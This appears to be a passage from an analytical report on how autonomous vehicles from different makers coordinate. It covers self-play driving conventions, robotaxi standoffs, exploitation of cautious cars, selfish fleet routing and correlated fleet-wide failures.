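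The policy became very good at deciding who goes first. In one test, an accident blocked all but one lane of a motorway, and the cars had to merge into that lane. Early in training they left their lanes and crashed. Later they stayed in lane, but only the cars on the right got through. After about 90 million km of practice, every car got through in all 100 runs. Merging three streams of traffic without traffic lights became reliable only near the end of training.

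When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set all the cars to put safety first, the cars drove for an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. For comparison, American drivers have one police-reported crash about every 829,000 km. The result is impressive, but every car ran the same program, so it gives only an upper limit on how safely cars from competing makers would drive together.

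During training, each car received its own random weights for comfort, caution, traffic lights and so on, and no car could see another's weights. Some drove cautiously, and a few would drive against the traffic. But as *SHRED* (2026) points out, this variety comes from settings inside one shared network. That network learned both how to drive boldly and how to respond to a bold driver, so the two behaviors were bound to fit each other, whereas programs from two makers don't come from a shared network.

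*DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play, in which a policy practised with up to ten copies of itself, with a simpler method, in which a policy learned to control a single car among recorded and scripted traffic. The two policies had similar average scores on six tests, and self-play had no consistent advantage.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu looked more closely at the conventions that come out of self-play. They trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, using much the same approach as Gigaflow but with networks about a tenth of the size. They then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. The cars would have collided if both had kept their speed.

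There were no collisions, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road, the opposite of what the law requires. Hiding the road line from the cars changed who yielded in only one of the 63 encounters, so the cars had a working convention that barely depended on the road markings.

This is the clearest evidence among these studies that self-play can produce a private convention. If one of the two cars followed the law instead, it would keep going on the main road, even in the many cases where the self-play car on the side road would also go, and it would wait on the side road, even in many cases where the self-play car on the main road would also wait. Sisask and colleagues did not test this pairing, and the self-play car might react in time. Still, the mismatch has the same form as the one between the uphill rule and the first-come rule, and testing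 a policy only against copies of itself would not reveal it.

Their training data also shows that one careless driver makes a collision much more likely. About a tenth of the simulated cars received almost no penalty for collisions. About a fifth of all pairs included one of these cars, but those pairs had 49% of the collisions. The size of the other car's penalty made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that one driver can do only so much to avoid a collision without the other's cooperation.

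### Self-play cars among other programs

Some tests put a self-play policy among cars that run something else, usually a simple script. When Sisask and colleagues ran their policy in CARLA, a driving simulator with scripted traffic, it sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle and met another one coming the other way. Both cars braked in time, but then neither made way for the other. The policy got stuck in 17% of the CARLA scenarios, although that figure also includes cars that stopped by themselves in tight turns. It also caused two collisions by failing to yield at a four-way stop. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies depend too much on other vehicles cooperating.

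Gigaflow's policy did much better in the same simulator, but 33% of the faults recorded against it there were gridlocks, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute to CARLA's own cars. A separate test used simpler scripted traffic on real roads, and the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes. The researchers attribute more than half of these to the scripted cars and most of the rest to scenes that began with a collision already under way, typically with a pedestrian. They count only five as avoidable mistakes by their policy.

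That is a reasonable way to grade a driver, and scripted cars that swerve into others don't represent another maker's robotaxi well. But fault matters less when judging a whole population of cars. Two cars that block a street hold up everyone behind them, even though each maker may be able to show that its own car did nothing wrong.

Deadlock also seems to remain after other faults have gone. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most failures of a well-trained self-play policy are timeouts, in which the car keeps yielding or stays stuck until its time runs out. The game of chicken would suggest this result for cars that treat contact as a very bad outcome.

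Wei and colleagues repair these failures by rewinding the simulation to an earlier moment and letting the failed car try again in up to five styles, from cautious to aggressive. They keep a successful attempt only if it causes no new or earlier accident for any other vehicle and works again with fresh randomness. The policy then learns to imitate it. In their example, starting the retry late, when the cars were already stuck, and using the same style did not help. Who goes first is often settled before the cars stop, so a test needs to start while they are still moving.

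The BehaviorBench benchmark tests a driving policy in eight kinds of traffic, including simple scripts, replays of recorded drivers, and cautious, normal and aggressive learned drivers. It is about the nearest thing to a standard cross-play test for driving. The repaired policy scored higher in all eight kinds of traffic and resolved a substantial share of the timeouts. Just making the policy more aggressive did not balance safety and progress as well.

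However, the traffic in BehaviorBench does not change, while real makers all update their programs. If two makers each teach their cars to go instead of waiting, both cars may be bold when they meet, rather than both cautious. In the rounds example, moving both cars from 0.1 to 0.5 saves time, but moving both to 0.9 saves none and causes many more conflicts. An assessor would want to test updated policies against each other as well as against last year's traffic.

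*SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies may drift away from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) used a small amount of recorded human driving to limit this drift. About 35% of the resulting policy's remaining failures were still collisions in which it had not anticipated what a recorded driver would do. The recorded drivers could not react to the policy, which makes the test harsher than real driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) takes a similar approach with a small set of human recordings.

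Such training might also help cars from different makers coordinate. If every maker trains its cars to drive like people in the same city, the cars will share many conventions without any agreement between the makers. The result from Wang's team fits this idea. But people settle many close encounters with gestures and eye contact, which a program doesn't learn if it copies only the movements of their cars.

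### Standoffs in San Francisco and Austin

None of these simulations paired the driving policies of two robotaxi makers. Those policies do meet on public streets, but the evidence of how they interact there is so far a handful of videos and photographs.

The best-documented case involved only one maker. A video posted on December 6, 2025, shows three Waymos blocking a San Francisco street and a resident who had just driven out of a garage. Waymo said that two of its cars, both empty, touched at low speed during a multi-point turn on a crowded dead-end street (quoted in Zhou, 2025, *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*). The third could not get past them. The standoff ended when Waymo's roadside staff arrived and drove the cars back to the depot manually.

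Waymo supplied the driving policy for all three cars, so different conventions cannot explain this. The cars may not have been waiting for one another, though. The video shows only what happened after the contact, and the two cars may have stayed put because they had touched. Zhou also describes a video from November 2024 that looks more like a true deadlock. Two Waymos were stuck behind a delivery van in San Francisco. A third, trying to pass the van from the other direction, had stopped with a fourth behind it. Zhou does not report how that one ended. The two cases are good evidence that a shared program doesn't prevent robotaxis from blocking each other.

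凤凰网 reports that in the Austin standoff of October 2026, a Waymo and a Zoox met head-on between two rows of parked cars and a Tesla Cybercab got caught up in it. According to the person who filmed it, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab backed up several times to make room, without success. The report includes no statement from the three companies and does not describe how the standoff ended. Herger, who also posted the video, mentions earlier "duels" between two robotaxis but gives no details.

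In the rounds model, a car that pushes forward and a car that gives way should quickly settle who goes first, but the model assumes that yielding is always possible. In a narrow street, a car can yield only by reversing to a wider place. A parked car or another robotaxi may block its way, so two cars can agree on who goes first and still be stuck.

Something similar happened in Austin a week or so later. In *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, Alvarez (2026) relays November 3 posts by Chase Dowling, a passenger in a Cybercab. Dowling wrote that a Waymo turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab, while a second Waymo came up behind. Dowling's photographs show the Cybercab boxed in by the two Waymos. Alvarez includes no statement from Waymo or Tesla and does not say how the cars got free.

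If Dowling's account is right, the cars got stuck because one was in the wrong lane, not because their conventions clashed. A human driver in the Cybercab's place would have been just as stuck until somebody backed up. The incident still shows that a mistake by one maker's car can block another's, and that recovering from a mistake takes as much coordination as avoiding one.

These cases do not show how often standoffs happen. People film robotaxis when something odd happens, not when two of them pass each other normally, and nobody outside the companies knows how often they meet. Official crash data leaves out standoffs without contact. Waymo had reported more than 1,400 crashes to the American road safety regulator by November 2025, but Zhou notes that the data did not separate crashes with other automated vehicles from crashes with human drivers.

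The operators could estimate the rate of standoffs from their own logs. They would count the times their cars meet another robotaxi where only one can pass, and the times neither then moves for, say, 30 seconds. If n meetings produce no standoff, the true rate is below about 3 in n, with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one meeting in 1,000 ends in a standoff therefore takes about 3,000 meetings without one for each pair of makers. The count would have to start again whenever either maker substantially changes its driving policy.

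## Checking whether cautious or restrained vehicles are taken advantage of

A car that readily gives way will rarely end up in a standoff with a bolder one, but it may lose time whenever they meet. It loses more time if other road users learn to expect it to give way.

*Exploitation* occurs when one agent gains because another agent's policy makes it predictably give way. In ordinary competition, the winner's gain does not depend on the loser backing down. For example, a driver who squeezes into a short gap on a motorway because the car behind is sure to brake is exploiting that car, whereas a driver who moves into a wide gap could do so in front of any car. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It uses "cut-in" only for an aggressive entry into a gap smaller than the accepted safety margin, which forces the car behind to brake immediately,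 and treats lane changes into ample gaps as routine.

### Searching for the best response

To test whether a driving policy can be exploited, an engineer first freezes it so that it no longer changes. The engineer then searches, by hand or with machine learning, for the *best response*, which is the behaviour that gets another driver the best result against that policy. Finally, the engineer measures how much worse the frozen policy does against that behaviour than under a fair arrangement.

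In the narrow-street game, for example, if one car advances and the other yields, the first loses no time and the second loses 4 seconds. If both yield, each loses 6 seconds, and if both advance, each loses 20. The table shows the best response to a frozen policy that advances with a given probability.

| Frozen policy's chance of advancing | Best response | Frozen policy's average loss (s) | Other car's average loss (s) |
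|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Advance | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Advance | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | Advance | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | Yield | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | Yield | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | Yield | 0 | 4.0 |

If the cars took turns at going first, each would lose 2 seconds on average. A car that always yields loses 4, so being exploited loses it 2 extra seconds per meeting and saves the other car the same amount. A frozen policy that advances only occasionally does worse than one that always yields, because the other car still advances and they sometimes clash. Once the frozen policy's chance of advancing exceeds about 0.27, the other car does best by yielding. Even then, the frozen policy must advance more than a third of the time to do better than one that always yields.

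Two cars that always yield each lose 6 seconds every round, so an always-yielding car does better against an exploiter than against a copy of itself. An engineer who used self-play as the benchmark would wrongly conclude that nobody was exploiting the car.

The last row shows the problem with aiming only for a policy that nobody can exploit. Nobody can exploit a car that always advances, but two such cars clash every time.

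A search can prove that a policy is exploitable, but it can't prove that the policy is safe from exploitation, because it may miss the best response. The engineer also has to restrict the search to behavior that real drivers would show. Ramming another car is an attack rather than exploitation, because it harms the other car but gains the driver nothing. To confirm what caused a gain, the engineer can repeat the test with a policy that doesn't give way and see whether the gain disappears. The same method would work for a purchasing agent that concedes too easily, or for bargaining between models of unequal ability.

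### Pedestrians and cars that are sure to stop

The best-known prediction of exploitation is about pedestrians. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) treats crossing the road as a game of chicken. Stepping out saves time, but most pedestrians stay on the kerb because of the small risk that a distracted, drunk or malicious driver will hit them.

In a simple model, a pedestrian steps out if the time saved is greater than the chance of being hit multiplied by the harm, measured in time. Suppose a pedestrian would save 20 seconds by stepping out and counts being hit as equal to losing 30 million seconds, or about a year. If one driver in 100,000 would fail to stop, the expected loss is 300 seconds, so the pedestrian waits. If only one car in 10 million would fail to stop, the expected loss is 3 seconds, so the same pedestrian steps out.

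Automated cars would then be slow in busy streets, which could put people off using them. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball compares riding in one to driving down "a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". Cities could respond with fences, fewer crosswalks and stricter enforcement against jaywalking. Or they could welcome the change, giving central streets to pedestrians and having cars drop passengers at the edge, in which case the exploitation may be good for the city even if it costs carmakers money.

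The argument depends on the cars stopping every time and on people knowing that they will. But cars can't always stop in time. A car at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop, so stepping out any closer is dangerous however the car is programmed.

Robotaxis also do not always stop when they could. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* relays a test by Geoffrey Fowler, who wrote in The Washington Post that more than a dozen Waymos failed to stop in one week as he tried to use a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. Waymo told Fowler that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. Pedestrians who know this cannot count on the car to stop, so they have less incentive to step out, but it also means that the cars sometimes fail to yield to people who have the right of way.

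Pedestrians in experiments have not shown the boldness that Millard-Ball predicted. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat, and observed 67 people who met the seemingly driverless car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) summarises this and two similar studies. In two of the three studies, people crossed much as they would in front of an ordinary car, and in the other they were less comfortable in front of the automated one.

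*Wait or cross?* (2026), by Dommes and colleagues, describes a French virtual-reality experiment with 30 younger and 30 older people. Participants hesitated in front of automated cars, starting later and taking longer to cross. But when an automated car gave way in the near lane while human-driven cars approached in the far lane, they tended to accept shorter gaps. An automated car that gives way may therefore put pedestrians at risk from drivers in the far lane who are not yielding.

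These results are evidence against the idea that people will step out in front of any driverless car they see. They are less relevant to Millard-Ball's prediction, because people who are new to driverless cars have good reason to be careful, and his prediction concerns a city where most cars are automated and people have had years to learn how the cars behave.

### Drivers who cut in

Drivers have shown more signs of taking advantage. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) tested 18 people on a quiet, straight road in the Netherlands. Each participant waited at a junction as a test car approached at 40 km/h, and lowered a hand at the last moment they judged it safe to pull out in front of the car. In some runs the car carried a fake lidar and a "Self-driving" sticker. The same professional driver always controlled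 the car, and Soni and colleagues kept its behaviour similar in both conditions, so any difference should come from what participants believed about it.

Participants accepted significantly shorter gaps in front of the supposedly automated car. After Soni and colleagues told some of them good things about the car's abilities, that group's average gap fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds. They also left only 1.3 seconds when they moved back into lane after overtaking the car, compared with 1.7 seconds before anyone had received information.

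There was no difference in how closely participants followed the test car or how much room they left beside it. They were bolder only when they were ahead of it, where its driver would have to react. Exploitation would produce this pattern, because trusting a car to brake helps a driver ahead of it but not one following it. But participants gave hand signals instead of actually pulling out, and they knew which version of the car they were facing, so they may have signalled more boldly than they would have driven.

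Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 short recordings of real traffic made by Waymo cars. They found 706 cases of a human driver moving in front of the Waymo and 3,172 cases of a human driver moving in front of another human-driven car nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of the other cars. When they compared only cars travelling at similar speeds, the gap in front of the Waymo was still about 1.7 metres shorter.

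At first sight the result supports the Dutch experiment, but several details weaken it:

- The most extreme cases went the other way. Gaps below 5 metres made up 9.1% of the moves in front of Waymos and 14.4% of those in front of human drivers.
- Drivers who moved in front of a Waymo were typically about 7 km/h faster than it. Alhuraish and colleagues take this as a sign of exploitation, but a car that is faster than the one behind is pulling away, which makes a short gap less dangerous.
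- The published figures conflict. The median for the smallest distance during the whole manoeuvre is 12.10 metres, which cannot exceed the median distance at the start if both follow the paper's definitions.
- Waymos leave more space ahead of them, which could change which gaps drivers use, even if those drivers don't notice that the car is automated.

Alhuraish and colleagues also point out that drivers may have learned that a Waymo brakes smoothly and reliably, and so consider a shorter gap safe. The researchers distinguish this from deliberate exploitation. By the definition above, it is still exploitation if the Waymo has to brake, because the driver gains from the Waymo giving way, whatever the driver's motives. A better test would compare the same car in the same traffic with and without its visible sensors, as the Dutch team did, but with real lane changes.

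Other research found little or no change. The British transport laboratory TRL had people overtake and pull out at junctions in a driving simulator. Automotive Testing Technology International reports that the researchers varied how many cars were automated and how easy they were to recognise, and that most drivers drove as usual. A few told TRL that they felt more confident pulling out in front of an automated car. TRL called its conclusions tentative because this was a pilot study. TRL suggested that drivers knew too little about automated cars to treat them differently.

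Trust may explain part of the disagreement. In a ten-driver Chinese field test cited by Soni and colleagues, people who believed in automated cars followed them more closely, sceptics kept further back, and neutral drivers made no distinction. In a 17-driver German simulator study, people under time pressure were more likely to pull out in front of an automated car. An average over all drivers can therefore hide a minority who take advantage, and that minority could grow as people gain experience.

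### What a cut-in costs and whether cars can resist

A single cut-in delays a cautious car only slightly. Suppose the cautious car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 60 metres behind the car in front. Another car, 5 metres long, moves into that gap and settles 36 metres behind the car in front. Once the cautious car has restored a 60-metre gap behind the new car, it is 41 metres further back than before, a delay of about 1.4 seconds. Twenty such cut-ins on one trip would delay it by about 27 seconds.

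The extra braking may matter more, because each cut-in can start a disturbance that the vehicles behind may enlarge. A maker that looks only at its own vehicles' journey times would miss this effect.

Makers can discourage exploitation by making a car less predictable or by giving it a way to respond. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) tested the second approach in an online driving game. In game theory, a Stackelberg leader commits to a move knowing how the other player will respond, as a driver does when going ahead of a car that is sure to yield. Participants took the right of way from the automated car, but did so much less often after it had responded in a way that left them worse off.

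A punishment that is harmless in a game could be dangerous on a road. *Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (2024) describes a cruise control that resists a cut-in by speeding up to pass the other car, but drops back if that driver is aggressive. In simulated cut-ins with 30-metre gaps, it was less safe than ordinary adaptive cruise control because overtaking is riskier when the gap is longer. Even a system that eventually backs down gives up some safety by contesting the gap.

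### More assertive robotaxis

Waymo has made its cars less willing to give way. Its senior director of product management, Chris Ludwick, said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive" (*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley, 2025). For example, a Waymo may now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck. Ludwick said the change was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

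Other people noticed the change. Bindley reports that a Waymo at a four-way stop set off with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, and that another began accelerating as soon as a pedestrian had passed its front. Earlier Waymos waited when they reached a stop sign at the same time as another car. These are anecdotes, but Waymo's explanation leaves little doubt that the change was deliberate.

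Waymo may have made these changes for reasons other than exploitation. Some of them help the car deal with obstacles that aren't taking advantage of it, such as the delivery truck. The company reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers, but that figure does not compare Waymos before and after they became more assertive.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how this affects other makers' cautious cars, and the standoff in Austin is only one incident. In the earlier rounds example, the cautious car nearly always waits for the bold one. The cautious car's maker could accept the delay or make its cars bolder, but bolder cars would lead to more conflicts.

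### Selfish routing on two roads

A car can also give way to cars it never meets, by leaving the faster road to them. In *selfish routing*, each driver takes their own quickest route. Traffic settles into a *Wardrop equilibrium* when no driver can save time by switching routes alone. This equilibrium can be slow for everyone.

Suppose all traffic has to choose between a bypass and a bridge. The bypass always takes one hour. The bridge takes as many hours as the share of traffic that uses it, so it takes half an hour with half the traffic and an hour with all of it. The bridge is never slower than the bypass, so every individual driver takes it and the trip lasts an hour. If the share on the bridge is x, the average time is

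x × x + (1 − x) × 1

The average travel time is lowest, at 45 minutes, when x = 1/2 and half the drivers take 30 minutes while the other half take an hour. Selfish choice makes the average trip a third longer than necessary.

A company that steers a whole fleet has a reason to hold some cars back, because each car it sends over the bridge delays its others. Let the fleet have half of all traffic and individuals the rest. All the individuals take the bridge. If the fleet sends a share y of total traffic over it as well, the fleet's total time is

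y × (0.5 + y) + (0.5 − y) × 1 = y² − 0.5y + 0.5

The minimum is at y = 0.25, so the company sends half its cars over the bridge and half round the bypass. The bridge now takes 0.75 hours, so individuals travel for 0.75 hours, while the fleet's cars average 0.875 hours.

With two equal fleets and no individual drivers, each company has to allow for the other's cars. If the companies send shares y₁ and y₂ of all traffic over the bridge, the first company's average time is lowest when 2y₁ + y₂ = 1. By symmetry, each sends 1/3 of all traffic. The bridge then takes 2/3 of an hour, and each fleet averages 7/9 of an hour.

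| Who chooses the routes | Share of traffic on the bridge | Individuals' time (hours) | Fleet's average (hours) | Overall average (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals only | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| One fleet with half the traffic | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.8125 |
| Two equal fleets | 0.67 | – | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| One fleet with all the traffic | 0.5 | – | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In this example, whatever the fleet's size, its restraint saves each individual twice as much time as it saves the fleet's cars on average. A fleet with a share s of the traffic averages 1 − s/4 hours, and individuals take 1 − s/2. By the definition above, the individuals exploit the fleet, but the fleet is still better off than if it had sent every car over the bridge. An assessor should therefore check whether restraint leaves an agent worse off overall or only less well off than the others.

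### When one fleet holds back more than its rival

The best-response test also shows whether a restrained fleet can be taken advantage of. Suppose two equal fleets agree to send half their cars over the bridge, which gives each the ideal average of 0.75 hours. If one company keeps to the agreement, the other's best response is to send three-quarters of its cars over the bridge. The company that breaks the agreement then averages about 0.72 hours, saving nearly two minutes per trip, while the other company's average rises to about 0.81 hours, an increase of nearly four minutes.

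Once both companies respond to each other, the average trip takes 7/9 of an hour, which is closer to the ideal than to the full hour it would take if individuals chose their own routes. The benefit shrinks further with more competitors. With n equal fleets, the average is 1 − n/(n + 1)² hours, or about 0.86 hours with five fleets and 0.92 with ten. Each company has fewer cars of its own to protect from delay, so it has less reason to avoid crowding the bridge.

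A car that also counts the delay it causes to strangers is much easier to exploit. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) adds this delay, measured as *marginal travel time*, to the reward of simulated automated cars, and its title gives its conclusion. On the two roads, each car that joins the bridge adds x hours to the combined time of the others. A car that gives their delay full weight therefore counts the bridge as 2x hours and avoids it when x is above 1/2.

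If all cars did this, traffic would reach the ideal split. If only half do, those cars all take the bypass and spend an hour there, while selfish drivers cross the bridge in 30 minutes. The average trip is still the ideal 0.75 hours, so a city that looked only at the average would see no problem. But the considerate cars have gained nothing, and any one of them could halve its travel time by becoming selfish.

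### Networks with automated vehicles

Automated cars can also lengthen journeys when nobody is being exploited. *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State of Traffic Networks?* (Mehr and Horowitz, 2019) studies automated cars that need less road space than human-driven ones but choose their routes just as selfishly. In one network, replacing 10% of the human-driven cars with automated ones raised total delay by about 3%, from 504.3 to 518.6.

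This is a form of Braess's paradox, in which adding road capacity slows traffic down. In the example, only a link in the middle of the network can carry more automated cars than human-driven ones. The extra capacity attracts drivers to that link, and they crowd the roads leading to and from it.

Mehr and Horowitz proved that total delay cannot rise if all traffic has the same start and destination and automation increases the capacity of every road by the same proportion. If the proportions differ between roads, delay can rise, and the same cars on the same roads can settle into patterns with different total delays. With several starts and destinations, delay can rise even when the proportions are equal. In their example, a wealthy district adopts automated cars first, and its residents' trips get faster while trips elsewhere get slower. If the proportions are equal and delay on every road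 increases linearly with traffic, total delay can rise by at most a third.

*Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani, 2018) examines how much worse selfish routing can be than the best possible routing. The *price of anarchy* is the total delay under the worst selfish outcome divided by the lowest possible total delay. For the bridge and bypass, it is 1/0.75, or 4/3, which is the classic upper limit for identical cars when delay rises linearly with traffic.

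With two kinds of car there is no such limit. In an example adapted from Lazar and colleagues, one road again always takes 1 hour. The other takes 9 hours multiplied by the amount of human-driven traffic on it, and automated cars add no delay. There is 1 unit of automated traffic and 1/9 of a unit of human-driven traffic. Under selfish routing everyone takes the second road, which then takes an hour. Under the best routing, human drivers take the first road, which also takes an hour, and the automated cars have the second road to themselves and need no time. Total delay falls from 10/9 to 1/9, a factor of ten. Lazar and colleagues use a general number in place of 9, and the factor grows without limit as that number increases.

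The human drivers are no worse off than in the selfish outcome, but the arrangement would not last without some control. Any one of them could save almost the whole hour by moving to the empty road, and if they all moved, everyone's trip would take an hour again.

Real cars always add some delay, so Lazar and colleagues also calculated limits that depend on k, the largest ratio between the road space that the two kinds of car need. They consider values from 1 to 4 realistic. If delay rises linearly with traffic, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 for k = 1, 2 for k = 2, and 16/3 for k = 4. These limits are worst cases over all possible networks, so they don't predict what will happen in a particular city. They show assessors that a result proved for one type of agent may fail when a second type joins, even if both are equally selfish.

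### Simulated fleets

Neither of these mathematical studies models a company that coordinates its cars, but recent simulations come closer to doing so. *RouteRL* (2025) describes a tool for simulating how individual automated cars and whole fleets choose routes among people who adapt to them. One question it is meant to answer is whether human drivers are "prone to exploitation by collective AV fleets".

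*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) gives automated cars different aims, from minimising their own travel time to maximising other people's delay. The first aim can lead to exploitation, where cars save time by slowing others down, while the second is sabotage. A fleet that loses time itself in order to delay others is a threat to the city, but a competitive market gives it no reason to do this.

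The results of such simulations depend heavily on whether people adapt. If people kept to their old routes, a simulated fleet could leave a fast road half empty without anyone filling it, and its restraint would seem safer from exploitation than it is. *Collaboration Between the City and Machine Learning Community is Crucial* (2025) simulates 22 drivers who choose between two routes every day. In the versions with adaptation, human drivers switch routes with a probability of 10%. The drivers all leave at the same time every day, a simplification noted in the paper. An assessor would learn more from simulating two rival companies that lose customers when their trips are slow.

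### Whether restraint survives competition on journey time

How much restraint a company can sustain depends on what it competes for. The fleet on the two roads kept half its cars off the faster road because this reduced its own average travel time. But its customers can see that people who drive themselves take 45 minutes, while the fleet's passengers average 52.5 minutes and the half sent on the bypass take an hour. If customers leave because of this, the fleet shrinks and the company has less reason for restraint.

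If the company tries to close the gap with individual drivers instead of lowering its own average, it can send every car over the bridge. Everyone then takes an hour, so the company's customers travel for 7.5 minutes longer than before but are no slower than their neighbours. The same happens with two fleets if each cares only about being faster than the other. A company can therefore abandon restraint that benefits its own cars, even though doing so makes everyone slower.

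Restraint that mainly benefits others has even less support. A car that reduces stop-and-go waves has to keep a large gap from the car ahead, and much of the benefit goes to the drivers behind it. Passengers are unlikely to choose a slower ride to help other drivers unless a city or an employer pays for it.

Caution about crashes should last longer than courtesy at stop signs, because a maker's own crashes lead to injuries, lawsuits and lost permits, and a lack of courtesy usually doesn't. Waymo's changes are consistent with this, since the company presents its cars as both more assertive and much safer than human drivers. But one company's account is not enough to tell how assertive cars can become before safety suffers, especially once several makers have made the same change.

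## Weighing one shared program against many different ones

Many of the problems between different makers' cars would disappear if every car ran the same program, because the cars would all have the same conventions. They could still get into standoffs, as the three Waymos in San Francisco did, and they would all have the same faults.

### One fault in a thousand cars

*Correlated failure* means that machines tend to fail at the same time. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, and on any given day each has a 1% chance of a fault that stops it. If the faults are independent, about 10 cars stop on a typical day, and more than 20 stop only about once in two years. If the fault is in a program that all the cars share, nothing happens on 99 days out of 100, and on the other day all 1,000 cars stop. The average is 10 cars a day either way, so a regulator who looks only at the average can't tell the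 two situations apart.

Now suppose ten makers run 100 cars each, and each maker's cars share their faults only with one another. Exactly one maker's cars stop on about 33 days a year, and two or more makers' cars stop together on one or two days. The average is still 10 cars a day. The city gets many smaller disruptions instead of a few disasters, which is usually better because it can clear 100 cars from its streets much more easily than 1,000.

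Most real cases lie between independent and shared. Let ρ be the correlation between the faults of any two cars, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). The faults of n cars then average out only as well as those of a smaller number of independent cars:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With 1,000 cars and a correlation ρ of 0.1, the effective number is 9.9. Adding more cars barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

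### When whole fleets stopped

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, according to a company statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The cars got through 7,000 dark signals. But as the power cut lasted into the evening, their requests increasingly overloaded the remote staff, Waymo told the city in testimony reported by The Voice of San Francisco.

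According to Waymo's own figures, cited in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the company's 829 cars in the area stalled for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions, and 96% of those stoppages ended without anyone having to fetch the car. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, counts at least 63 manual retrievals. It also says more than 1,500 cars stalled, apparently confusing stoppages with cars. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold.

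Asking for confirmation is a sensible precaution for a single car, but it caused trouble when hundreds of cars did it and relied on the same staff. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 19 arrive each minute, they can keep up, but if 25 arrive, the queue grows by 300 an hour. A test of one car at one dark junction would not reveal this problem.

If the cars had come from several makers, the requests might have gone to several teams. But the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and cars with entirely different programs may depend on the same network.

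A similar failure occurred in Wuhan on March 31, 2026, when cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the middle of the road. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, and police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026)). According to a commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. Other vehicles rear-ended some of them, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

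That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Baidu had not published a detailed cause by early September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) described a limited restart in Wuhan's outer districts. If the explanation is right, the design had the same weakness as Waymo's. Stopping is a reasonable response for one car that loses its connection, but not for a hundred at once on main roads. A draft national standard from June 2026 would require cars to handle lost communication on their own.

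A company that uses different software can still be denied new permits because of another company's failure. After Baidu's outage, China stopped issuing new permits to self-driving companies, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and relayed in The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*. Permits resumed in July, according to San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*.

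Waymo's recall of June 2026 followed a shared failure that emerged more slowly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the American road safety regulator, Waymo cars drove past closure signs into motorway construction zones in Phoenix once on April 11 and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The recall covered 3,871 cars, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

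Several of these cars made the same mistake at the same closure, but the fleet did not all fail at once because most of the cars were not near a construction zone. The recall was Waymo's second in just over a month, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026).

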